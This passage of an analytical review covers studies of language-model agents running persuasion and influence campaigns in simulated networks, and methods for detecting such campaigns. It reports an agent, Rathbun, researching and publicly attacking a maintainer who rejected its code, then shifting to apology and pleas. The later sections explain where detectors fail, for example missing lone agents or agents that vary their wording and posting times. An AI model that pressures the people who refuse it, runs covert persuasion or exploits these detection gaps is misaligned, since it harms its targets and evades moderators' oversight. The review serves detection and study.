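The persistence and recovery figures come from a mathematical model in which influence spreads like an infection and people move between being susceptible (S), influenced (I) and recovered. The influenced group changes at a rate of βSI − (α + ν)I, where β is how readily people become influenced, α is recovery through awareness and ν is the effect of repeated exposure. In this equation, a positive ν makes people leave the influenced group faster, the opposite of the slowdown that Asif and colleagues report. Until they explain this, the 28% figure is weak evidence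 that repeated posts have a growing effect.

The study also can't show which order works best, because Asif and colleagues varied the order of the tasks between participants so that any effects of order would cancel out. Their participants responded to an AI's suggestions in private, and none of the tactics was an accusation, an apology or an appeal for sympathy.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found measurable shifts in opinion after one 15-minute voice conversation with an AI. It suggests daily use could have a substantial cumulative effect, but this is a conjecture, since the experiment measured only one conversation.

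None of these experiments compares different orders of tactics across sessions. To do that, a researcher could show people the same accusation, apology and plea, each on a separate day, vary the order between groups, and measure people's opinion of each side after every post.

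## Experiments in simulated social networks

The forum experiment by Smith and colleagues had only one reader to influence, whereas a public campaign has many, who see different posts and pass some of them on. To study such campaigns, researchers build simulated social networks in which language models play both the campaign's agents and the public.

As in the forum experiment, researchers can repeat each run of a simulation and record every step, including the plans that models write before posting. The software can also log which posts each account saw. Unlike the Zurich experiment on Reddit, a simulated campaign doesn't deceive anyone. The main drawback is that the readers are models, so the results are better evidence of how agents behave than of how people would respond.

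### Measuring opinions round by round

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, from August 2026, is the most useful of these studies for comparing agents' plans with their posts. The researchers kept only the follow links from five small Twitter networks and had a language model play every account, 18 to 42 per network. In half of the runs, one persuader account argued for a policy statement, such as a ban on selling new petrol cars from 2035. In the other half, a second persuader argued against it. The researchers assigned the persuaders' goals, and the remaining accounts behaved as ordinary users.

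Each run lasted ten rounds. In each round, the persuaders acted first, for example by posting, commenting or reposting. The other accounts then read up to ten posts with recent replies and responded, and the software measured their opinions afterwards. The researchers ran every combination of the two set-ups, five networks, 55 statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

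To measure an account's opinion, the software asks the model how far it agrees with the statement, with seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A language model gives each possible answer a probability, so the software can use all seven probabilities instead of only the most likely answer. It rescales them to add up to 1 and calculates a score:

b = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅ + 6 × p₆) / 6

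Here p₀ is the probability of "strongly disagree", p₆ is the probability of "strongly agree", and the score b runs from 0 to 1. If an account gives 30% to "neutral", 50% to "lean to agree" and 20% to "somewhat agree", its score is (3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.65. If the probabilities after the next round are 10%, 50% and 40%, the score is about 0.72. The most likely answer is still "lean to agree", but the higher score reflects a shift toward agreement. However, the score is the same, 0.5, for an account that gives 50% to each extreme and one that is certain it is neutral.

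The researchers counted an account as moved if its score changed by at least 0.10 over the run. With one persuader, between 69% and 83% of accounts in the four sparser networks moved towards it, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. The researchers think a lone persuader gets drowned out when every account hears from all the others.

The starting scores are another possible explanation. The researchers gave accounts close to the persuader high starting scores and distant ones low scores, down to 0.1. In the densest network, nearly all accounts therefore started in agreement, and their scores had less room to rise. The instructions for any account below 0.3 described it as having no strong opinion. An account that followed those instructions would answer "neutral" and score about 0.5, which could look like persuasion. The researchers also measured opinions before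 the accounts saw any posts, so they could check how much of the rise came from this mismatch.

The content of the posts did matter. In a small extra test of 32 runs, the researchers reversed the position in the opening post, and opinions moved in the opposite direction in three of the four combinations of model and set-up.

The researchers also estimated how much each post contributed. With two persuaders, each extra post an account saw from the supporter was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055 in its score that round, and each extra post from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Accounts saw about 50 posts from each side, so over the run these changes add up to a rise of roughly 0.16 to 0.26 for the supporter's posts and a fall of 0.22 to 0.32 for the opponent's. With one persuader, the association was close to zero, so only the runs with two persuaders provide evidence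 that more posts move scores further. The estimate also treats all of a persuader's posts as interchangeable, so it can't distinguish 50 accusations from a series that moves from accusation to apology to plea.

### How much of a plan reached the posts

Before acting, each persuader wrote down its strategy for the round. A second call to the model then produced the actions, including the text of any post or comment. Another model, GPT-5 mini, labelled both the strategy and the text using Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, which are reciprocity, commitment (appealing to what readers have already said or done), social proof (citing what other people think or do), authority, liking and scarcity.

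Overall, 72.7% of the principles in a plan also appeared in the text that followed. The largest drop was in social proof, which GPT-5 mini found in 84.8% of plans but only 49.6% of texts. Commitment dropped from 90.2% to 74.7%, while authority, liking and scarcity dropped by 5 to 9 percentage points. Reciprocity rose from 14% to 16.5%. The researchers looked for cases where a persuader expressed social proof by reposting a popular message instead of mentioning its popularity, and found almost none.

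Some of the gap could come from the labels. A post that mentions "families across the state" is harder to label as social proof than a plan to "show that others support this." Two people checked the labels on 50 messages and judged 87.3% of them correct, but they did not check the labels on the plans. They also saw the model's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

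If the gap is real, a plan can exist without appearing in full in public. Suppose the bird-map agent had planned a complaint, an apology and a plea, and each had a 72.7% chance of appearing in its post, independently of the others. All three would appear only about 38% of the time (0.727³). The true figure could well be lower, because the persuaders planned only for the current round and the model wrote the text immediately afterwards. A plan made a day ahead has more opportunities to fail, as the published plans of Rathbun and Tom suggest.

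### Whether tactics changed between rounds

*Belief Cascades* doesn't report whether persuaders changed tactics from one round to the next. It combines the labels from all ten rounds, so a persuader that cited authority for five rounds and then tried to be likeable for five would look the same as one that mixed the two throughout. The logs contain the plan and text for every round, so the researchers could still check this.

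The reported mix of tactics depended on the topic and the opposition. The GPT models appealed to authority in 81% of messages about technology policy but in only 7% of those about cultural norms. When GPT-4o had an opponent, commitment's share of its tactic labels rose by 9.5 points to 35.5%, and it relied less on liking. GPT-4.1 used scarcity more. These are differences between runs, so they don't show that any persuader changed tactics during a run.

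The tactics associated with success also depended on whether the persuader had an opponent. For the GPT models, messages that appealed to liking were more common in successful runs when the persuader was alone, but more common in unsuccessful runs when it had an opponent. This is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that one sequence would work everywhere. A plea that does well on an agent's own blog might do badly on a pull request where the maintainers can answer it.

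As in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, an analysis by round would have to account for the instructions. The prompt directed persuaders to monitor reactions and adapt, and to provide a strategy in every round. It also limited them to a single post in the first round.

The replies gave persuaders little feedback to adapt to. Only 12.4% of the other accounts' messages softened a stated view and 0.18% reversed one, although the scores showed many larger shifts. By the second or third round, 94% of the other accounts' messages used at least one principle that a persuader had already used, but much of this overlap could be chance because there are only six broad principles. A persuader that judged its success from the replies could easily have dropped a tactic that was working. Reactive sequences may therefore follow the tone of the replies more closely than real changes of opinion.

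### Campaign agents that repeated what worked

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) showed more clearly how agents use feedback. In its simulation, ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary accounts, half of which shared the campaign's politics. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times, for 50 steps each time. They also ran a larger simulation with 500 accounts, including 100 campaign agents, over 300 steps.

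The researchers set the goal and varied how much the campaign agents knew about one another. In the first version, the agents knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met privately every five steps to review how their posts had performed. Each agent made three recommendations, and a separate agent combined them into five strategies for the group.

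Campaign agents reposted one another more when they knew who their teammates were. In an earlier version of the paper, based on three simulations per version of the experiment, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that 82% of the agents' reposts were of one another's posts when they knew only the goal, 96% when they knew their teammates, and 94% when they also held meetings. Their posts also spread slightly further. In the 2026 version, a campaign post, together with its reposts and comments, averaged 3.74 posts in total when the agents knew only the goal, 4.22 when they knew their teammates, and 4.37 when they also held meetings.

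Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate almost as well without meetings as with them. They say they gave the agents no guidelines on how to coordinate, but they write in the appendix to the 2025 version that the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". If it did, some of the improvement could come from those instructions and not just from knowing the names.

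The full headline of Ballon's (2026) university news release, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, includes the words "Without Human Direction". This fairly describes the individual posts, but the researchers chose the goal, the hashtag and the members of the team.

The agents adapted to results mostly by repeating what they or their teammates had already done. One explained that it was repeating a message because a similar one had already "gained some engagement and support". Others reposted whatever their teammates had reposted. The meetings led to similar advice, such as amplifying successful posts, keeping the message consistent and using the same key phrases. One agent suggested rotating the focus, meaning that different members should cover different parts of the message, not that the campaign should change tactics over time.

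Agents that react to feedback therefore don't always vary their posts. An agent whose posts are succeeding has a reason to repeat them, whereas Rathbun's apology came after a hostile response. These campaign agents had allies to repost their messages, and half of the public was sympathetic, so the experiment isn't a good test of what they would do after a public failure.

Orlando and colleagues measured when ordinary accounts first used the hashtag and how many campaign posts they had seen by then. Over 80% of the accounts that shared the campaign's politics used it after seeing ten campaign posts, while the others needed more. The researchers didn't label the tactics in the posts or study their order. Even the order of action types would be hard to interpret because, according to the 2025 version, a random draw partly determined whether an agent posted, commented or reposted.

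### Campaigns with an order built in

In some simulations, the researchers set the AI agents' goals. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a simulated platform on which an AI manager and 1,000 AI campaign accounts ran influence operations among 10,000 simulated users. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to reduce trust in public institutions.

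Each campaign had ten phases, based on earlier accounts of how people run influence operations:

1. reconnaissance;
2. narrative design;
3. infrastructure, when accounts establish a presence on the platform;
4. content production;
5. laundering, when accounts relay material through other sources;
6. integration into wider conversations;
7. amplification;
8. absorption, when users continue to see and react to the material;
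9. adaptation;
10. evaluation.

The software allowed only certain actions in each phase. For example, campaign accounts couldn't publish campaign material before the fourth phase. Within these limits, the manager and the accounts chose the narratives, wording and individual actions. The manager received summaries of platform activity and changes in opinion. In the adaptation phase, it could revise its guidance, return to an earlier phase or move on to the evaluation.

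Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that the system chose its own actions once the researchers had specified the goal and the limits. The phases still followed a set order, apart from any return to an earlier phase. That order applied to the work rather than the tactics, so an account could in principle accuse, flatter or plead in any phase that allowed it to post. Olejnik and colleagues don't report how often accounts used each tactic.

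For each campaign, Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations, with one simulation in each pair including the campaign and the other omitting it. They measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 and calculated the campaign's effect by subtracting the average change without it from the average change with it. The effect was 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.132 for eating insects. Trust in public institutions fell by 0.336 more with the campaign than without it.

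Opinions on Russia and insects shifted mostly during content production, whereas trust in institutions fell most during amplification. This shows when opinions moved but not whether the order of the phases helped. Testing that would require runs with the phases reordered or some of them omitted.

IO Factory's formula for changing opinions also makes it difficult to study the order of tactics. When a user encounters a relevant post, a language model rates the post, and the software multiplies seven factors:

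change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's own weight × repetition × rate for the topic × direction × confidence of the rating

The repetition factor reduces the effect of seeing the same post again. With a decay factor of 0.5, the second viewing would count half as much as the first and the third a quarter as much. But the formula has no term for the tactic that came before. An apology would have the same effect before or after an accusation, unless the accusation had already changed the user's trust in the account or was considered in the rating. Real readers might well respond differently depending on the order.

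In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) scripted their campaigns even more tightly. They simulated 1,000 accounts and used a fixed program to control the campaign's accounts, which made up as much as 45% of the total. In one type of campaign, these accounts spread a chosen message from the start. In the other two, they watched the discussion to identify the dominant message, then supported or opposed it whenever a suitable post appeared.

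Accounts in the last two types would seem reactive to an outsider because their posts depended on what other users wrote, but the researchers had decided in advance that the accounts would watch first and respond later. Directed sequences, like planned ones, can therefore include reactions. An investigator who sees an account responding to other people's posts still needs to ask who wrote the rule for responding.

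The researchers measured opinions before the campaign and after each quarter of it. Campaigns that opposed the dominant message changed opinions most. But each type of campaign dealt with a different subject, so the subject, rather than the method, may explain the difference.

### An election with two scandals

Agents in *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) had more freedom to choose their tactics. Two candidates and 16 voters, played by eight different models, argued on a simulated version of Twitter. Bao assigned their roles, political views and personalities, but didn't give them a list of persuasion techniques. After the simulations, another model labelled their messages using a set of 25 techniques.

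The agents used most of the 25 techniques. In 11 simulated elections, they wrote 43,037 posts and comments, which received 125,254 labels, or about 2.9 per message. The most common were appeals to credibility, emotion and logic. Self-deprecation, which might cover some apologies, was rare. With so many labels on each message, it would be hard to tell whether an agent had switched tactics or used both all along.

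The agents could adapt to the posts, news and opinion polls they saw, and they kept diaries that included their plans. On days 4 and 8, a separate agent created a scandal about the leading candidate. This would be a good opportunity to study a reactive sequence, since the time of the scandal is known. Bao could compare the candidate's tactics before and after it, or rerun the same election without it, and check the diary for any change that was already planned. But the published results are only counts of how often agents used each technique over whole simulations.

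One episode shows how a persistent message can arise without anyone assigning it. Some voters began demanding that candidates put their promises in "ink", which Bao takes to mean signed, written policy documents. "No ink, no vote" became a slogan, and eventually most messages were about it. One voter repeated its demands after a scandal, writing "Scandal or not". All the agents saw the same feed, so they may have copied the demand from one another, and their diaries could have carried it from day to day. On a real platform, an investigator might take a slogan like this as evidence of a coordinated campaign.

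### The limits of simulated audiences

When the audience consists of models, their existing opinions can affect the results. In *Belief Cascades*, when two persuaders competed, average opinions ended up close to the model's opinion of the statement without any network or posts. A persuader might therefore appear to win because the model already agreed with it. The persuaders and readers in each run also used the same model, which may have made the readers unusually receptive to the persuaders' arguments.

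Simulated opinions can also drift without a campaign. In simulations by Buitrago López and colleagues with no campaign accounts, agreement with one message fell over time while agreement with another rose. Comparing runs with and without a campaign helps remove this drift, but it doesn't show that people would respond to the campaign in the same way. The wording of the questions may also affect the results. *Belief Cascades* prompted the accounts for their opinion just after telling them that they could change their beliefs in response to "compelling arguments". The study didn't compare their responses with those of people.

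The campaigns also had advantages that a single new agent would lack. In *Belief Cascades*, the lone persuader had the most followers in the network. Campaign agents made up 20% of the accounts in the simulations by Orlando and colleagues, which had no moderators to suspend them, and about 9% in IO Factory. Rathbun was one agent, and maintainers could close its pull requests. Its readers could also share the posts elsewhere, check its claims and hold a grudge, which could change how they received an apology.

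As in the forum experiment, the researchers assigned the goals or roles, so the results can't show how often an agent would start a campaign on its own. The time scales were also short. With ten rounds, an agent has ten chances to change tactics, but readers get no overnight break between posts to forget the accusation or calm down. ElecTwit simulated days, but its agents all acted together at set hours.

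Most of these experiments used models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are well behind those now in use. IO Factory used the newer Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough for many organisations to run themselves. When Orlando and colleagues tried models smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, the agents often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. Model ability affects what these simulations produce, so the lack of a planned sequence of tactics in them is weak evidence about what current models would do.

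## Detecting a campaign from public behaviour over time

Researchers who run a simulation can read the plan behind every post, but a moderator on a real site usually has only what an account published, when, and how people replied. Researchers who study influence operations have many methods for finding manipulation in such records, and some work very well on accounts run by language models. But most of the methods look for fake accounts or groups of accounts that act together, so they are not designed to find an agent like Rathbun, which posts alone and openly under one name.

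### Why single posts reveal so little

A moderator who judges posts one at a time may have nothing to act on, as with the bird-map posts. The campaign is visible only when the posts are compared. They share an author and a grievance, and their tone keeps changing while the map remains deleted.

Covert accounts can be just as hard to judge from single posts. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to other people's posts, mostly in support of Republican candidates. The accounts posted more than 130,000 times and received 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts. No single account seems to have had much impact. The accounts mainly offered opinions rather than falsehoods, and many replies were about sport, probably as camouflage.

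The best evidence of how the network operated came from text posted by mistake. Some posts included notes meant for the operator, such as a remark that the text complied with the user's request, and in one reply the account described itself as a model trained by OpenAI. Linvill and Warren used these leaks to work out that the operator had switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, in June 2024. A more careful operator would leave no such clues, so an investigator would have to rely on patterns across many posts.

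### Models that sort actions into phases

The oldest approach is to sort an operation's actions into stages by hand. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a "kill chain" of ten phases, so called because breaking any link can disrupt the operation. Operators may acquire accounts and other assets, disguise them, gather information, coordinate, test a platform's defences and evade detection. They may also post without targeting a particular audience, engage a specific one, break into other people's accounts, and try to keep the operation going after it is caught. Investigators assign each action they observe to a phase. They can then look for the earliest point at which someone could have stopped the operation, or compare the same operation at different times.

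Rathbun's search through Shambaugh's history would count as gathering information, and its link on the pull request as targeted engagement. But the accusation and the apology it posted there would both count as targeted engagement, so the model wouldn't show the change from one to the other. The last phase is more helpful because it covers what an operation does after a setback. One of its examples is "Alice Donovan", a fake journalist created by Russian military intelligence, who wrote to editors after her exposure to protest her innocence.

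DISARM is a larger framework of the same type. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Phases* lists plan, prepare, execute and assess as its four phases. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) counts sixteen tactics and more than a hundred techniques within them. The "plan" phase includes planning a strategy and analysing the target audience, according to *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025). That phase suits a military intelligence unit, which certainly makes plans. An AI agent may have posted without a plan, so an investigator who fills in the phase by default is assuming something the investigation needs to establish.

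Neither framework has an accuracy figure, because a person does the sorting. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) criticises DISARM for relying on manual labelling and lacking a standard evaluation. Nimmo and Hutchins restrict their model to what investigators can observe or show with high confidence, so it leaves out an operation's strategic goal. They designed it mainly for operations in which people target other people, not for analysing genuine social movements. Both frameworks are useful checklists for describing a campaign that someone has already found.

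### Turning an account's actions into a string

Other methods start from the full list of an account's actions. "Digital DNA", introduced in 2016, writes each action as a letter, so that an account's history becomes a string, like a DNA sequence. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), the method looks for behaviour that a group of accounts shares, and some later versions turn the strings into images for an image classifier. Looking for shared behaviour doesn't work for a lone agent, because there is no group to match it with.

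BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization) uses two alphabets to encode an account's behaviour. In the first, T is an original post, p a reply, r a repost and a dot a long pause. An account that replies, posts and then reposts, with long pauses between, becomes "p.T.r". The second alphabet records whether each post contains text, links, hashtags, images or mentions. The usual next step, described in *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024), is to cut the string into two-letter "words" and count them, so that software can compare accounts as lists of numbers.

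*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) used BLOC to compare each account with its own past, which makes the method more relevant to a lone agent. The researchers split each account's BLOC string into segments, for example wherever the account paused for over an hour, and measured how much each segment differed from the previous one or from everything before it.

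One of their measures, cosine distance, depends on how often each item occurs. Suppose that an account writes three posts and one reply in its first segment, then one post and three replies in its second. Counting single letters for simplicity, the distance is:

1 − (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.4

Identical proportions would give 0, and segments with nothing in common would give 1. But this calculation ignores order, so "TTpp" and "pTpT" would count as identical. The second measure uses file compression, which is sensitive to order:

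distance = (C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))) / max(C(s₁), C(s₂))

Here C is the compressed length of a string, and s₁s₂ is the two segments joined together. If the second segment repeats the first, the joined string compresses to about the same length as the first segment alone, so the distance is close to 0.

Ariyarathne and colleagues summarised each account's distances in 20 numbers and classified the account by the most similar accounts whose type they already knew. People's behaviour tended to change moderately, while some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically. In tests on tens of thousands of Twitter accounts, the method separated bots from people with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that are flagged. Botometer-v4, an established detector that uses more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92.

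The researchers also tested 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to spread content such as cryptocurrency scams, along with an equal number of human accounts. The bots changed the content of their posts more than people did. The F1 score for detecting them was 0.94, compared with an average of 0.88 for 32 influence operations.

Those results don't carry over easily to an agent like Rathbun. For the influence operations, Ariyarathne and colleagues classified each account by comparing it with the other accounts in the same dataset, including its known accomplices. They also found that patterns of change differ between campaigns, so a classifier trained on one campaign may not recognise another.

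The alphabet is a bigger problem, because the bird-map agent's three forum posts would become "T.T.T" in any order. Ariyarathne and colleagues point out that other researchers could replace BLOC with another way to represent behaviour. If A stood for an accusation, B for an apology and C for a sympathy appeal, the string would be "A.B.C" and its reverse "C.B.A". They haven't tested an alphabet like this, and three letters would be far too short for their method. Their bot test included only accounts with at least 20 posts.

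### Inferring what an account responds to

A string of actions leaves out what other people did in between, but inverse reinforcement learning includes it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn rewards. The inverse method starts from the actions and estimates which rewards would explain them.

*Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) applied that method to Twitter accounts that people had run for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. At each step, an account was in one of three states: other users had just shared its post, had replied to or mentioned it, or had done nothing. It could then post, share something, reply or stay silent. For each account, the software estimated a reward for each of the 12 combinations of state and action, describing how strongly the account seemed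 to favour that action in that state.

Luceri and colleagues trained a classifier on these rewards, using 342 trolls and 1,981 ordinary users. Its AUC was 89.1%, meaning it would rank a random troll as more suspicious than a random ordinary user about 89% of the time. It caught 79.5% of the trolls but also flagged about 17% of ordinary users, which would be many people on a large site. Trolls kept posting new material regardless of how others responded, while ordinary users seemed to care more about having their posts shared. Grouping accounts only by how often they performed each action had not separated trolls from ordinary users.

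*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of them linked to a Russian agency. Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the rewards that would explain a user's actions, reached an F1 score of 93.4%. A related method that learns to imitate each user reached 94.9%, and a classifier based on the text of the posts reached 91.2%. Counting how often each user took each action in each state gave 93.9%, so estimating rewards did not improve detection in this study.

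After only three actions, the counting method scored 91.4%, compared with 74.2% for the text-based method. Trolls often began by starting several threads in a row, whereas most newcomers replied to existing ones. When Schneider and colleagues replaced 40% of the actions at random, the counting method still scored 90.9%.

Both studies concern campaigns that people ran years ago, and agents may respond to feedback quite differently. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their posts then matched their stated personas less closely. Such an agent would look more like the ordinary users in the Twitter study than the trolls, so a detector based on indifference to feedback could miss it.

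The general approach could still help with sequences, since a reactive agent's next tactic should depend on the last reply. An investigator would first have to divide "someone replied" into refusal, criticism and praise, because Luceri and colleagues treat an angry reply and a grateful one as the same state. With silence as a fourth state, five tactics would give 20 combinations, and Rathbun's four posts about matplotlib could fill at most four. Even with more data, a high estimated reward for pleading after a refusal would mean only that the agent tends to plead after refusals. It could do so because of a plan, a habit copied from people or an instruction from its operator.

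### Labelling the tactics in the text

Detecting a change from accusation to apology requires labelling what the posts say. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, has helped make this a standard task. Since 2020, its organisers have asked teams to build software that finds persuasion techniques, such as name-calling, appeals to fear and appeals to authority, in news articles and memes. The lists of techniques were made for propaganda, so they cover accusations fairly well but have no category for an apology.

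A current language model can label posts from a written definition, which makes it easy to add categories, but its labels are not always accurate. At the 87.3% accuracy found in *Belief Cascades*, and if errors are independent, a model would label all three bird-map posts correctly only about two-thirds of the time (0.873³ ≈ 0.67). A single error would change the apparent sequence. The true rate might be lower, because an apology that repeats the complaint is hard even for a person to classify.

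Some software already collects such labels over a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is unrelated to the DISARM framework, describes an interface that warns users after a chatbot's third reply. The warning names the kind of pressure in the latest reply and tags earlier replies that used a tactic, so users can see that the manipulation began while the conversation still felt ordinary. A summary shows the share of replies with a tactic, the tactics used and the chatbot's hidden incentives. The software can do this because it has the whole chat. Rathbun's posts were split between a blog and a code-sharing site, so someone would have had to gather them first.

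### Why coordination detectors miss a lone agent

Much of the research on influence operations looks for coordination, which means accounts behaving so similarly that they are unlikely to be independent. A detector may link two accounts because they shared the same posts, mentioned the same people or were active at the same moments. Orlando and colleagues, for example, compared which posts each pair of campaign agents had reposted. They also measured the density of the network, which is the number of directed links between accounts divided by the number possible, n × (n − 1) for n accounts. Density cannot be calculated for a lone agent because the number of possible links is zero.

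Ariyarathne and colleagues compared their own method with three coordination detectors. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Method | ChatGPT botnet | Average of 32 influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Change in each account's behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Two of the coordination detectors identified the ChatGPT accounts almost perfectly, so fluent writing by a language model isn't enough to evade them. Scores were much lower when the tactics were more varied, and the detector based on shared posts scored zero on nine of the 32 operations.

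*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, describes a more recent example, in which four accounts wrote 32% of the Moltbook comments collected by 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their wording varied more than that of other accounts, so a search for similar text would probably have missed them. The short gaps between their comments revealed them, but a campaign run from a single account would not produce this signal.

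Rathbun and Tom also disclosed that they were agents, so the matplotlib maintainers and Wikipedia's editors would have learned nothing new from a detector that identifies bot accounts.

### Signals in a single account's history

One sign of a campaign by a lone agent is a change of tactic after a refusal, such as Rathbun's move from submitting code to attacking the maintainer who had rejected it. The change is stronger evidence if the agent behaves differently when people accept its work, so an investigator should also check what it posted after successes and after other refusals.

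A change of audience is easier to check because it doesn't require interpreting tone. Rathbun went from addressing the maintainers to addressing open-source developers in general, and Tom moved from a Wikipedia talk page to its own blog and Moltbook. But Tom had already lost access to the talk page, so it may not have moved to gain support. An investigator needs to know where the agent could still post.

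An agent's public posts can show that it researched its target, as Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh did. Such research is stronger evidence of effort directed at one person than an angry tone is. But the posts reveal only the research that the agent used.

The agent may also keep linking back to one grievance. Only a few of the posts on Rathbun's and Tom's blogs concerned their disputes, so a rule that flagged accounts for devoting half of their posts to one dispute would miss both. It would be better to look for several posts about the same event in a short period, particularly if they address different audiences.

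A customer with a justified complaint might show all four signals. After a company refuses a refund, the customer might post on a review site, look up the company's record and link to the original complaint in every post. None of the detectors above was tested on these signals, so the signals' error rates are unknown. They are enough reason for a person to read the whole series of posts, but not to remove any of them.

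### Timing as evidence of autonomy

Even if the posts clearly form a campaign, the operator may have directed it. Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones on Moltbook using only their posting times. Li expected Moltbook's four-hour schedule to make autonomous agents post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment.

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by the average interval. If the intervals are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4, the standard deviation is about 0.7 and the CoV is 0.18. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4, but their CoV is 1.3. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

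The February 12 version of the study covers 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but 82% of them had posted too rarely to classify. Of the 9,838 that had posted at least five times, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The 54.8% figure seems to be the source of Shambaugh's 54% figure for humans pretending to be bots. If so, Shambaugh's figure is a share of agents, not of activity, and it includes any agent with irregular timing.

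An agent can post at irregular intervals without a human prompting it. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between its posts is then √(1 − p). If it posts 30% of the times it wakes, its CoV is about 0.84, which Li's method treats as ambiguous. The method would classify it as autonomous only if it posted more than 75% of the times it woke.

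The site's outage could cause even larger errors. A security breach took Moltbook offline midway through the study. Li describes the outage as lasting about 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full fourteen days, except during the outage, would have a CoV of about 1.56 with a 68-hour gap and about 1.02 with a 44-hour gap. Either value would classify this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. The description of the method in Li's earlier version, dated February 7, doesn't mention removing this gap.

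Li uses the outage as the main check on the method. The site had reset every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the 36.9% seems to be left over from the earlier version, which covered fewer agents. The figure in the newer version is 54.8%, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The outage itself may also explain some of the difference, because agents that posted both before and after it have a long gap in their records, while the many agents that joined later don't. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li writes that the timer-driven agents came back first.

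The supporting evidence also weakened between the two versions. In the earlier version, irregular agents were more likely to have owners with no Twitter followers, and their posts scored higher for signs of human involvement, such as promotion. In the newer version, neither post content nor account ownership was significantly associated with timing. Li interprets this to mean that the measures capture different aspects of human influence, but it could equally mean that timing is a poor measure of it. The study included no agents whose prompting was known, so it can't show which explanation is right.

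The share of autonomous agents also varied widely by period. In three-day windows, it was 9.2% around the time of the breach, 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% in the last days of the study.

Regular timing is decent evidence that software triggered the posts, since few people would prompt an agent every four hours through the night. But neither regular timing nor Rathbun's 59 hours of continuous activity shows who chose the tactics. Irregular timing is even weaker evidence about an agent in a dispute, because the agent may post whenever someone replies.

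### Proposals for monitoring, and objections

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms should monitor this kind of behaviour continuously. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such agents could vary their writing and posting times enough to escape detectors that look for similarity. A single agent can do all of this except coordinate with others.

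Schroeder and colleagues first propose detectors that scan live traffic for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits of how platforms use them. The detectors would judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, so nobody would have to decide which posts are true. They also want software to track shifts in the narratives accounts promote, which might detect a lone agent. To prepare for new tactics, researchers would simulate swarms and adjust the detectors to catch them.

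Users could also turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm and briefly explains why. For a lone agent, a simpler version might be enough, in which the site shows the account's earlier posts about the same dispute next to the latest one. Someone who came across the bird-map agent's plea would then also see the accusation, and the site wouldn't have to call anything manipulation.

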